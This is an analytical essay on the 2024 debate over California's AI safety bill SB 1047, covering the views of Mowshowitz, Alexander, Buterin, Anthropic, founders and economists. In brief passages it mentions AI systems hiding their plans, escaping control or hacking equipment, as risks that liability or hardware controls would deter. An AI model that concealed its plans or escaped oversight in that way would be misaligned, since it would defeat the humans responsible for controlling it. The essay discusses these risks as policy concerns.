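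The first concerned modified models. If Meta released a model and another company used ten times as much computing power to train it further, Meta would still have been responsible for the result. Mowshowitz proposed making the second company responsible once it used 25 percent of the original training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was less.

The second fault was in the test for dangerous capabilities, which measured how much harder a crime would be without any covered model. As such models became part of ordinary office work, almost everything would be harder without them, so a developer might be blamed because its model had helped a criminal run a payroll. Mowshowitz wanted the comparison to be with a criminal who had access only to models known to be safe.

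He also conceded that the bill had drawbacks no redrafting could remove. Companies would spend money on lawyers and on paperwork to protect themselves. Large companies might eventually influence the rules in their favour. If nobody found a way to make open models safe, the bill might eventually limit how capable they could be.

The August text met several of his requests. For a model just over the size threshold, its new limit on fine-tuning was close to the 25 percent he had suggested. It adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation, as he had asked. It did not adopt his comparison with safe models, but it excluded harm from publicly available information. The new text also dropped the rule on uniform prices, a change he called a "strict improvement" under the heading "Price Controls are Bad". It kept CalCompute but did not guarantee that anyone would build it, and he no longer thought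 it worth arguing about.

Mowshowitz changed his mind on at least one point. The early drafts also covered cheaper models with similar performance, which Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought was meant to keep out small competitors. In May, Mowshowitz defended this against Chilson as a "highly reasonable rule". In August he preferred the dollar threshold, and wrote that critics had "rightfully lambasted" a very early version for relying on capabilities. He seems to have meant the same rule.

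Other amendments went further than he wanted. He had hoped the Frontier Model Division would give the state some expertise in AI, and he found it "rather scary" to delay large fines until after a serious harm. Even so, he thought the amendments had reduced the bill's costs much more than its benefits, and he called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He wrote in the same guide, however, that the situation justified a stronger bill.

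### The comparison with AB 3211

People are usually lenient towards bills that serve a cause they favour, and another California bill of 2024, AB 3211, offers a way to check whether Mowshowitz was. Assembly Member Buffy Wicks wrote it so that people could tell AI-generated content from human work. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the bill would have required AI providers to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermarks" into whatever their systems produced. The Assembly passed it unanimously.

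After Ball raised the alarm about AB 3211, Mowshowitz read the bill and published *RTFB California's AB 3211* in July. He called the bill "stunningly terrible" and compared it point by point with SB 1047 as it stood before the August amendments.

| | AB 3211 in July 2024 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Labelling of AI-generated content | Prevention of catastrophes |
| Developers affected | All, including individuals | Those spending over $100 million on training compute |
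| Standard | "Maximally" indelible watermarks | Reasonable assurance, later reasonable care |
| Effect on existing models | Withdrawal of nearly all of them | None |
| Deadline for reporting problems | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $1 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater | A share of the cost of training compute |

He reached the fourth row by working through the bill's rules for older systems. A provider could keep one available only if it built a decoder that recognised the system's output with 99 percent accuracy, or proved that nobody could mistake the output for human work. Nobody knew how to build the decoder, and any system worth using would fail the second condition. He calculated that Meta's maximum fine would be about $7 billion. *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, on the website Understanding AI, also pointed out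 that requiring "maximally indelible" watermarks might force companies to replace theirs whenever someone invented a better one.

Mowshowitz asked of both bills how many people they covered, whether anyone could comply, and whether the rules took cost into account. He also treated amendments to both bills the same way. When Wicks's bill was narrowed in August from text, images, audio and video to only the last three, he called the change a vast improvement, though he still thought the bill's costs exceeded its benefits.

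He was less even-handed in how he read the two bills, taking AB 3211 more literally than SB 1047. In February he had mocked critics of SB 1047 for assuming that officials enforce every law exactly as written. If they did, he said, "Everyone would be in jail within the week." Yet his claim that AB 3211 banned nearly all existing systems depends on reading that bill exactly as written. The wording partly justifies the difference, because a judge has more room to interpret "reasonable" in SB 1047 than "99 percent" in AB 3211. Still, if he had read AB 3211 with the good faith he showed SB 1047, he would have expected officials to enforce it less strictly than written.

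His verdicts also depended on how much good he thought each bill could do. He regarded deepfakes as among the "mostly mundane harms" that society can deal with as they arise, but feared that advanced AI might kill everyone. Someone with the opposite priorities could apply the same cost-benefit test and prefer AB 3211.

The bill never reached Newsom. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August, according to the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). California pursued the same aim through other laws. A later Assembly committee paper lists duties on large AI platforms from August 2026, large online platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028.

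### Libertarians on both sides

In the August guide, Mowshowitz explained why he found the debate "so bizarre". One reason was that it involved "so many hardcore libertarians including on the pro-1047 side". Another was that most participants had never examined legislation so closely, so they were shocked by routine features of the law, such as its reliance on the word "reasonable", its use of round numbers as thresholds, and penalties for lying on government forms. He said he sympathised, since none of this is intuitive, especially to a libertarian.

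In May he had already listed the idea that the bill's advocates were "statists that love regulation" among the biggest misconceptions about it. An anonymous commenter on the Q&A agreed, describing many of the main advocates as old-school free-market libertarians who had discovered that AI seemed likely to destroy the world. The commenter claimed to be one of them, and guessed that the bill also had supporters who simply wanted a more powerful state or weaker technology companies.

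Mowshowitz named no libertarian supporters and gave no count, so his remark is only the impression of someone who knew the people involved. Ball's opinion is better evidence because he opposed the bill. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted after the veto, Ball described the AI safety movement as generally techno-optimist and "skeptical of massive state interventions in the economy". His description is of the online AI safety community and would not fit all the progressive groups and unions that also supported SB 1047.

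Mowshowitz also did not think that libertarians were obliged to support the bill. He listed three good reasons to oppose it. A person might not believe in catastrophic harm from AI, might think that even negligent companies should be free to release their models, or might object on principle to almost all regulation and not find the risks "so exceptional as to overcome that". Musk's post had presented AI as one risky product among many, while Mowshowitz allowed that a libertarian might need to see AI as an exception to support the bill.

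### Penalties after the harm

The weakest part of Mowshowitz's case is its reliance on negligence law to prevent harms that no lawsuit could repair. He wanted advance duities because a developer might risk causing losses much larger than it could pay. But the August text allowed civil penalties only once there was harm or an imminent threat, and the developer of a $100 million model could face a first penalty of at most $10 million, 2 percent of the bill's $500 million damage threshold. A court could have added damages, but a bankrupt company could not have paid them, so the threat of a lawsuit would have deterred a developer less as the potential catastrophe grew.

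Mowshowitz acknowledged the problem bluntly in the August guide, asking, "What good is this if we are all dead?" He also asked what would happen if the developer could not pay, or if the model was already on the internet and nobody could withdraw it.

Mowshowitz answered that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous developer in advance, although he admitted that this was "a high bar to clear". He also argued that transparency would let the public raise the alarm before a disaster. That works only if developers respond to criticism or someone in government knows enough to act on it, and the amendments had just removed the office he hoped would supply that knowledge. In 2025 outsiders could see that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework, but the document was still months late. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could at least have sought a court order.

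Mowshowitz did not claim that transparency would be enough, but he told readers who wanted a stricter law that the most urgent need was to know what developers were doing. He said that a year earlier he would happily have accepted a bill that provided this much.

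## Scott Alexander: support from a writer who distrusted the California legislature

Mowshowitz won over readers including Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and earlier wrote Slate Star Codex. Alexander distrusted California's legislature and had spent years attacking the medical regulation he dealt with as a doctor. He has also published a long critique of libertarianism, so his politics are hard to label.

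### Friendly to markets, but not a libertarian

Around 2012 Alexander wrote *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017 with a warning that it no longer completely reflected his views. In the FAQ, he expressed admiration for libertarians who study a policy and often conclude that the government should stay out, and said he was leaning in their direction. He objected to people who start from the belief that "government can do no right" and never examine the policy.

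Much of the FAQ is about how markets fail. In one example, a man sells his house to an incompetent wasp farmer. Both are happy with the deal, but the neighbours, who had no say in it, get stung. In another, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But any farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so a voluntary agreement fails unless somebody enforces it. Musk's 2017 argument that an AI company would hurt itself by pausing alone has the same structure. Nintil's *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a rebuttal more sympathetic to libertarianism, called Alexander's document well argued but held that properly defined property rights could solve such problems.

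In *A Something Sort Of Like Left-Libertarianism-ist Manifesto* (2013), Alexander argued for free markets with a generous safety net, and for taxes and subsidies over bans. He wrote that if the government bans mercury in industry, a chemist who later finds a hugely valuable use for it has to lobby a whole agency, but if the government taxes mercury heavily instead, she can pay the tax and start her company. He called regulation a "blunt instrument" that discourages start-ups and favours large companies with good lobbyists. He found no label he liked for these views, because "bleeding heart libertarian" was too long and "left-libertarian" usually meant anarchists.

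Alexander can fairly be called libertarian-leaning on economic questions, but not a libertarian. Econlib (2015) noted that the libertarian economists David Friedman and Bryan Caplan had both raved about him, although he had just criticised Friedman's case for a society without a state. Before the 2024 presidential election, he recommended Kamala Harris in swing states and either Harris or a third-party candidate elsewhere, according to Jeremiah's *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, the audio version of the blog.

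Alexander was at his most libertarian on medicine. In *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, written in 2021 after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an Alzheimer's drug that probably did not work, he argued that the agency was still much too strict. His main example was Covid testing. American laboratories had tests ready early in 2020, but the FDA would not let the laboratories use them. By 1 March, the United States had run 459 tests, while South Korea had run 65,000. He wrote that anyone who controlled the agency's strictness should push the lever "as far toward LESS as it is possible". He later admitted several errors in another example, about intravenous nutrition for infants. The free-market writers at Econlib recommended the post warmly.

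### Comparing the claims with the text

Alexander opened his spring 2024 post, *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, by saying that if the state senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. He had also read on Twitter that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI, or all AI. After reading Mowshowitz's analysis and the bill, he decided the bill was pretty good and had sounded bad because people were misrepresenting it.

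Alexander went through the objections and found some of them wrong. The bill would not ban open source, because the shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's possession. Small companies could modify a released model without testing it again. The cost would not be prohibitive either. Training a next-generation model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought testing would probably add less than 1 percent. Every big developer except Meta was already doing something similar. He offered readers bets on the cost and other predictions.

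Alexander drew on his own work to answer fears that the perjury clause could send developers to prison. He signed medical leave forms under the same penalty and would not go to jail if a diagnosis turned out to be wrong. In his view, the clause merely put developers on the "honor system".

Alexander was right about perjury but reached his conclusion about open source too quickly. He conceded in a footnote that the shutdown clause was ambiguous and that his reading relied on what Wiener's office had told the magazine Asterisk. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten reasonably objected that the bill itself should say so, since a private assurance would not bind a future regulator. The August text of the bill resolved the ambiguity.

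Alexander accepted that other objections were reasonable, including one about modified models that Mowshowitz had also raised. He thought the draft was vague about who would be responsible if a third party spent tens of millions of dollars training an open model further, and he wanted it clarified. This vagueness also qualified his assurance about small companies, because a developer worried about what others might do with its model could decide not to release it.

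Alexander was more puzzled by a clause that barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. It is hard to see how a company could test a model that does not yet exist. He asked whether the clause was just a general way of saying "if something bad happens, we can get angry at you". The final text applied the risk standard at a more sensible point, before the developer released the model or used it commercially.

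Alexander also agreed that the rule on cheaper models with similar performance was vague, because it did not say which benchmarks counted. He defended it anyway, since developers can easily game any particular test, and he expected officials to issue guidance and judges to use common sense. The legislature later dropped the rule.

Alexander worried too little about the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. He expected it to burden academics and small companies in perhaps thirty years, and hoped the legislature would have updated it by then, as California had updated a minimum wage that was once 15 cents an hour. But a commenter pointed out that American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970, when inflation alone should have raised that figure to about $80,000. Computing was also getting cheaper much faster than Alexander's thirty-year estimate implied. The $100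 million threshold, added later, was a better solution to this problem than relying on the legislature to update the limit.

Alexander agreed with the critics on one point. Like Mowshowitz, he accepted that the bill might eventually prevent the release of the most capable open models, but he approved of this. He doubted that even committed opponents of AI safety wanted a model proven to be dangerous available for download. He concluded that the bill was weak, carefully aimed regulation and a good compromise between safety and innovation, and he joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in supporting it.

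Some readers asked how Alexander, who had often attacked the FDA, could support a new regulator. A reply in the thread, apparently by Alexander, compared the bill to Phase 1 drug trials, which are small early safety studies, rather than the huge Phase 3 trials that make drugs so expensive to develop. It added that requiring Phase 1 trials would be especially reasonable if drugs harmed people who had not taken them. The wasp farmer example makes the same point, and Mowshowitz made a similar one about victims who never agreed to the risk. Unlike drug makers, AI developers would not have needed anyone's approval to release a product under SB 1047, a difference that matters to a critic of the FDA.

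### The Hanania objection

Alexander addressed one objection last and never claimed to have answered it fully. A week earlier, he had reviewed *The Origins of Woke* by Richard Hanania, a political commentator. The Washington Examiner described the book as an argument for weakening civil rights law.

In Hanania's account, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 began as a limited response to racism in the South. Its sponsors denied it would lead to racial quotas and added language against them. Over the following decades, presidents, judges and officials built a much larger system on top of it. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a hiring test could be illegal if it disadvantaged black applicants, even when the employer had not meant to discriminate. Any hiring method that produced unequal results was now a risk, so companies were under pressure to hire by race without admitting it.

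The law on harassment grew by steps that each looked sensible. The act banned discrimination. Bullying black employees until they leave discriminates against them, so an employer must not allow a workplace hostile enough to drive them out. Offensive jokes can help make a workplace hostile, so employers now police jokes, though nobody in Congress had voted for that.

Alexander checked the account of a racism case at Tesla in Hanania's book and found that it left out threats and other serious allegations. He also thought Hanania had failed to show that civil rights law caused the cultural changes of the 2010s. He found the book's history of the law more persuasive, and that was the part relevant to SB 1047. The bill required a state department to issue guidance on testing. Alexander expected the first guidance to be good, perhaps based on the work of METR, an organisation that tests models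 for dangerous abilities, but he could not promise that later guidance would be. He wrote that the same bill might turn out excellent or terrible, depending on whether it was "interpreted effectively by well-intentioned people, or poorly by idiots".

Alexander's best reply was that SB 1047 seemed better written than most laws, and clearer than the rules for medicine or aerospace. This does not answer Hanania, whose example was a law that failed to prevent quotas despite an explicit provision against them. Medicine is also a weak standard for Alexander to use, since he thought medical regulation had killed thousands of people.

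A commenter pointed to Alexander's own writing on how the ethics boards that oversee medical research began reasonably and grew until they obstructed it. Alexander, again apparently the one replying, accepted that this kind of growth was "the biggest risk". He argued that California was unlikely to leave powerful AI unregulated, and that a later bill would probably be less carefully limited to very large harms. Mowshowitz had said much the same. This argument favors SB 1047 over a worse law, but it gives no reason to think that SB 1047 would have stayed as written.

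A stronger reply is that only the attorney general could have sued developers for breaking SB 1047's rules, and only a handful of companies would have been covered. Civil rights law lets employees sue, so courts have had thousands of opportunities to extend it. These limits would have slowed the process Hanania described, though they would not have stopped officials from expanding their guidance. But another part of his account fits the final bill well. Hanania argued that when the rules are vague, each company tries to look at least as compliant as its competitors, and since they cannot all be above average, the standard keeps rising. SB 1047 would have directed courts to compare each developer's safety plan with its rivals' plans.

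### An alliance with socialists

By October 2024, when Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten about the veto, he was openly partisan. He called the bill's supporters "our side" and relied on anonymous sources among them. He also disclosed that a former girlfriend had once explained the risks of AI to a state senator who later took up the issue. In a footnote, he corrected a claim about the $20 million that Dan Hendrycks gave up. That sum was xAI equity that Hendrycks said he had turned down, and the stake he actually sold, in a safety company called Gray Swan, was worth far less.

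Musk's endorsement was useful against the charge that the bill was nanny-state politics, because that charge fit some of its other supporters better. Alexander suspected that one of them, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, would have supported almost any bill against AI, at least at first.

Alexander thought Newsom's reasons for the veto were weak. One of his sources took the governor to mean that the state should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models, which is close to what free-market opponents wanted. If Meta released a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, Alexander asked, was the state supposed to regulate al-Qaeda? Opponents could answer that terrorism is already a crime, but his point was that Meta would obey the law, while the threat of punishment does little to deter terrorists.

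Some supporters of the bill now proposed joining forces with unions and other critics of the technology industry. Dean Ball urged them not to, calling the idea an "unholy alliance". Alexander wrote that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted people like him. Coverage of SB 1047 in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs had changed his mind. He was cautious about reading too much into it, since Jacobin's article was by Garrison Lovely, a member of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI risk. But he thought the two camps had moved closer, because people worried about AI catastrophe now also worried about bioterrorism and inequality, and their fight against large technology companies had shown socialists that they were not working for those companies.

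Alexander was also tired of compromise. When Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, Alexander replied that supporters had already weakened the bill considerably, and that the industry had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He said it was up to Ball to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. He quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and added that he was starting to respect the socialists too. He proposed to see what each side offered and take the better deal.

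Alexander also predicted a policy victory in 2025 or within a few years of it. Newsom signed SB 53 in the autumn of 2025, and Wiener discussed in *Scaling Laws* what he had learned from the earlier defeat (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Alexander was right about the timing but underestimated how much a weaker bill could achieve. SB 53 is a narrower law on transparency, which is closer to what Ball had suggested than to a grand alliance with the left.

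Alexander did not think his willingness to work with socialists meant that his support for the bill had never been compatible with free markets. The United States and its allies had worked with "unsavory socialists" to defeat the Nazis, he wrote, and "kept their own commitments to capitalism and democracy intact". The timing supports him, since he endorsed SB 1047 in the spring because of what the bill said and considered the alliance only after the veto. He had also been open to compromise before. In 2013 he said he might support a higher minimum wage, which he considered inferior to giving poor people money, because the better policy was politically impossible.

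The wartime analogy is less comforting than he made it sound. America kept its capitalism, but Eastern Europe spent the next four decades under communist rule. Partners in a legislative coalition also usually have to pass each other's laws, which the wartime allies did not. A bill written with unions might include limits on automation that Alexander would reject on their own merits. In 2013 he had mocked a transit system for keeping workers whose jobs a machine could do more cheaply, which he saw as welfare disguised as employment. Taking the better deal would mean accepting some rules of that kind if the protection against catastrophe was good enough. He could still prefer markets, but his preference would have less influence on the law.

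By 2026 the alliance was taking shape but had run into difficulties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that public anxiety about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could bring concern about catastrophic risk into legislation. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* was less optimistic. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at length about extinction risk when he announced an AI bill, but Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his likely successor as leader of the populist left, talked about deepfakes and electricity costs. The article also quoted the analyst Anton Leicht, who expected labour and environmental groups to prevail when priorities clashed because they have larger lobbies and more voters. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had accused the established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development", a suspicion Alexander hoped the fight over SB 1047 had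 dispelled.

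## Vitalik Buterin, technology founders, Anthropic and economists

Mowshowitz and Alexander wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047. Support among others in the technology industry varied. Simon Last, who co-founded the software company Notion, backed the bill without reservation. Buterin praised part of it in August 2024 and criticised its main threshold five months later. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, but did not endorse it. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the software company Zapier, decided that the bill would do almost nothing and then signed a letter asking for a veto. Economists who blog from a market perspective gave it hardly any support.

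### Buterin: praise, then second thoughts

Buterin commented on the bill in reply to Musk's post. According to *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, a summary by the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank, he liked that the bill distinguished critical harm from AI's other ill effects. He took its medium-term aim to be mandatory safety testing, with developers barred from releasing any model that the tests showed could threaten the world. Coinspeaker reports that he called this the charitable reading. It is close to the final text, which barred release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

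The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* (2024), an article from another cryptocurrency project's news site, reports that Buterin thought earlier drafts could have restricted open models. He also noted that some people had spoken in favour of banning open weights, and asked whether someone might interpret the duty of reasonable care that way. Both outlets ran headlines that paired him with Musk as a backer of the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) used a weaker word, writing that Buterin had "praised" it.

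Buterin's approval of the bill's focus on a narrow category of harm fits his earlier writing. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2023) reported that Buterin endorsed much of the manifesto, including its complaint that fear and overzealous regulation had held some fields back. But he argued that AI differed fundamentally from other technologies and deserved unusual caution.

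Buterin called his programme "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that protect better than they attack, such as air filtration, open-source vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He reasoned that free societies do well where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people must live with constant danger or accept a permanent protector. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, noted that he preferred an open-source movement focused on security to closed companies, and that he disliked the enthusiasm for military technology among other advocates of fast progress. Someone with these views has reason to fear both an AI catastrophe and the powers a government might claim to prevent one. SB 1047 addressed the risk of catastrophe and, by covering only critical harm, kept the government's new powers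 fairly small.

By January 2025, Buterin had answered his own question about open models in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025). He disagreed with critics who said the bill threatened open source, because its cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models and might have exempted Meta's Llama 3. The figures support him on Llama 3, since Meta trained the largest version with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's computing threshold. However, an open model trained with three times as much computing would have crossed that threshold, so his argument holds for the open models of 2024 but not for their successors.

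In hindsight, he thought the more serious problem was that the bill, like most regulation, fitted the circumstances of its time too closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained its V3 model for about $6 million. OpenAI's o1 shifted much of its computing from training to answering questions, but the bill counted only the computing used in training.

The DeepSeek example is the more damaging one. Officials could not have lowered the bill's $100 million threshold to cover a $6 million model. The threshold reassured start-ups, but it also meant the bill could easily become outdated as models got cheaper. A defender could reply that the first model with a new and dangerous ability would probably be expensive, so the bill would have covered it. But cheaper models tend to match such a model within a year or two, and their developers could have released them without a safety plan or testing.

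Buterin preferred liability, as he said libertarian-leaning economists usually do, because it is general and does not depend on one stage of a technology. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what the AI does. If they had to pay for the harm, they would favour systems that follow their intentions over systems that act on their own. He accepted the objection that a user may be poor or anonymous, so somebody with money needs a reason to take precautions. Large customers would create some of the pressure by refusing to buy risky products. He also considered liability for companies that offer AI services and companies that build models.

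A less familiar proposal was to hold people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it in a catastrophe. This would apply d/acc through the law by giving owners of computers and laboratories everywhere a reason to secure them, without restricting AI development.

SB 1047 placed duties on developers and required identity checks at computing clusters. Buterin, by contrast, hoped that placing liability close to the final user would avoid harmful side effects, including "know your customer" monitoring.

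If liability proved too weak, Buterin would go much further than the bill. He described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. He thought ruling out exemptions mattered because militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

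Buterin placed d/acc in the classical liberal tradition and mentioned John Stuart Mill, though he also wants new ways to fund public goods and does not call himself a libertarian. He was sympathetic to SB 1047 but did not clearly endorse it. He defended the bill against its most common criticism, but his later essay gives better reasons to write a different law than to revive this one.

### Founders and employees

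Last's support was much less complicated. He argued for the bill in the Los Angeles Times, and Lekas argued against it in a companion article. Last, who designs products that use AI, argued that a start-up like his stood to gain because start-ups build on a few large models. If the developers of those models test them and reduce foreseeable risks, every product built on them becomes safer, and the start-ups have no duties of their own.

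He also disputed the free-market argument for regulating only harmful uses. He wrote that cyberattacks and biological weapons were already illegal, but that the law lacked "a way to prevent harm before it occurs". Like Musk, he pointed to safety testing for cars, aircraft and prescription drugs. An opponent could answer that punishment also prevents harm by deterring it, and Last did not explain why deterrence would fail here. He responded more persuasively to the fear that companies would leave California, since the bill would still have applied to a developer that moved its headquarters.

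Paul Lekas, who runs public policy for the Software & Information Industry Association, replied that developers would have to anticipate every possible misuse, and that the field had no accepted standards for measuring the risk. The first complaint is exaggerated, because the bill required only reasonable care against critical harms. The second is fair, because a court would have had little to compare a developer's plan with except its rivals' plans. Lekas likened the bill to halting production of a medicine because someone had overdosed on it, which is an odd comparison, since drug makers must test a medicine and win approval before they sell it. He wanted federal oversight of AI and thought lawmakers should deal with harms such as biased predictive policing, so he was not arguing as a libertarian.

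Few founders joined Last in public. In their statement after the veto, the sponsors named three start-ups that had supported the bill: Notion, Imbue and Magic.dev. The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* shows 228 signatures, many of them from founders and investors. That count is rough, because people signed through a web form and at least four signed twice, but the gap is still wide. The signatories included Anatoly Yakovenko, who ran the cryptocurrency company Solana Labs, and the chief technology officer of Andreessen's cryptocurrency fund, so Buterin's views can't be taken as representative of his industry.

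Knoop's name is fifth on that letter. He had originally opposed the bill because he thought research towards human-level AI had stalled, and he did not want anything to slow it further. In late August, by Mowshowitz's account, he decided the bill was a "no op", a programmer's term for an instruction that has no effect. He thought it might even be useful, because it could reassure worried people and head off something worse. But he would still have opposed any bill that did slow research.

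Mowshowitz found this attitude common and objected that it left no room for weighing costs against benefits. Knoop's reasoning has some logic, though, because if a law has no effect, the main reason to accept it is political, and the politics can change. But by signing the letter, he endorsed its argument that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the law would do nothing. He may have revised his view again or decided that a veto was safer, but in either case he counts as an opponent.

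In August, Mowshowitz judged that Danielle Fong, who runs the energy company Lightcell, opposed the bill only about as strongly as Anthropic favoured it. She then signed the letter asking for a veto too, adding that the bill should be "much more minimal" and that "reasonable care" was too unclear. Several mild supporters never asked the governor to sign the bill, though mild opponents were evidently willing to ask for a veto.

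Current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Newsom in September and asked him to sign the bill. The sponsors counted more than 120 of them by the time of the veto. They knew the models and would have had to carry out the tests, and those still at Google, Meta or OpenAI were contradicting their employers. But they were a small and self-selected part of the workforce. Other employees disagreed, and *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* carries the names of staff at Meta, Google and Nvidia, and of Lukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI.

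Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had written separately to California's leaders in August. According to Coinspeaker, they complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for AI regulation and then opposed an actual bill. They regarded this as another broken promise. Their letter is good evidence of distrust inside the industry, but it is unclear from any of these letters what the signatories thought about regulation in general, and the employees should not be counted as a free-market group.

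### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic wrote about SB 1047 twice. Its first letter, a "support if amended" letter sent to the legislature in July 2024, was closer to the free-market position than anything Mowshowitz or Last wrote. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but it considered the aims worthy and the drawbacks mostly fixable.

Its main request was that the law deter harm rather than enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Catastrophes from AI were still hypothetical, it argued, and developers were still working out which precautions were best. It therefore wanted the state to let developers choose their own safety measures and hold them liable if inadequate measures led to a catastrophe.

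The August amendments did much of this, chiefly by delaying most civil penalties until after a harm had occurred. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic expected the public to learn more about AI safety under the bill and companies to have a reason to invest in reducing risk, but still worried that officials might enforce the law too broadly and demand too many reports. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, describing parts of the bill as still "concerning or ambiguous". Amodei also told Newsom that the state needed some framework of this kind,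 whether or not it was SB 1047.

Mowshowitz thought "halfway" understated the concessions. In *AI #78*, an issue of his newsletter, he compared the requests with the new text and estimated that the concessions covered at least 75 percent of the requests, weighted by importance.

| Anthropic's requests, by Mowshowitz's count | Granted | Partly or mostly granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3 | 2 | 1 (dropping the customer checks at computing clusters) |
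| Minor | 5 | 3 | 1 (more time to report safety incidents) |

He supported the bill and chose the weights himself, but even in an unweighted count, Anthropic got eight of its fifteen requests in full and five more in part.

He criticised the principle behind the July letter more strongly. He was baffled that Anthropic believed AI might soon be able to cause a catastrophe, yet wanted the state to wait for one before acting, however reckless a developer had been. The best defence of Anthropic's position is that nobody in 2024 knew what good precautions looked like, so a rule written then might have locked in bad ones. The bill's final text partly addressed that concern by letting developers choose their own tests.

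Anthropic's second letter assessed the bill favourably but did not endorse it. The sponsors described it fairly when they wrote that the company believed the bill was "good on balance". Even this led some of the bill's opponents to call for a boycott, while some people in the AI safety movement complained that the company had lobbied to weaken the bill.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it would have had to obey the law, and it wanted lighter duties. It also already published a safety policy much like the protocols that SB 1047 required, so it would have had less to do to comply than a competitor without one. Neither interest fully explains its conduct. If Anthropic had cared only about cost, it could have opposed the bill, as OpenAI did, and if it had wanted to burden its rivals, it would not have asked for weaker enforcement.

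A year later, Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, with much less reservation. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. This was a harsher judgment of SB 1047 than the company had given Newsom, and like Buterin, it had become more critical after the bill failed. The criticism only partly fits the final text of SB 1047, which required audits and a means of shutdown but no particular tests. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but was unwilling to wait for them.

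### Economists

SB 1047 might have attracted some market-minded economists, because economists constantly make Mowshowitz's point about losses that fall on strangers. But Scott Sumner, Bryan Caplan, Arnold Kling, Alex Tabarrok, Kevin Bryan and Noah Smith, all economists or economics writers with a following online, do not appear to have published an endorsement of the bill. This doesn't mean they opposed it, since most economists never comment on most state bills. Tyler Cowen, who did oppose SB 1047, posted an attack on it in April 2024 on Marginal Revolution, the best-known economics blog of this kind, which he writes with Tabarrok. In that post, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) called the dangers that the bill addressed "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

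A year before the bill existed, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using liability to address the danger that an AI system might rapidly improve itself and escape control. The usual objection is that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Hanson answered that for each such disaster there should be many near misses, such as a system trying to hide its plans and failing. If courts made developers pay heavily for those, developers would have a reason to avoid the disaster itself. The scheme depends on the near misses coming first and on somebody noticing them. Because it needs no safety protocol, audit or state board, it is an alternative to SB 1047 and not evidence that Hanson supported the bill.

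Weil, a lawyer, made the fullest economic argument of anyone who approved of the bill's rules. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he called the duties on developers reasonable but argued for strict liability as well. He rejected the complaint that strict liability would discourage innovation, saying it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In his view, a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable to build, while a developer that doesn't pay for the damage it causes will tend to build things of less value to society. A market economist could accept this argument and still reject SB 1047, since it supports making developers pay for harm but barely addresses whether they should have to file plans.

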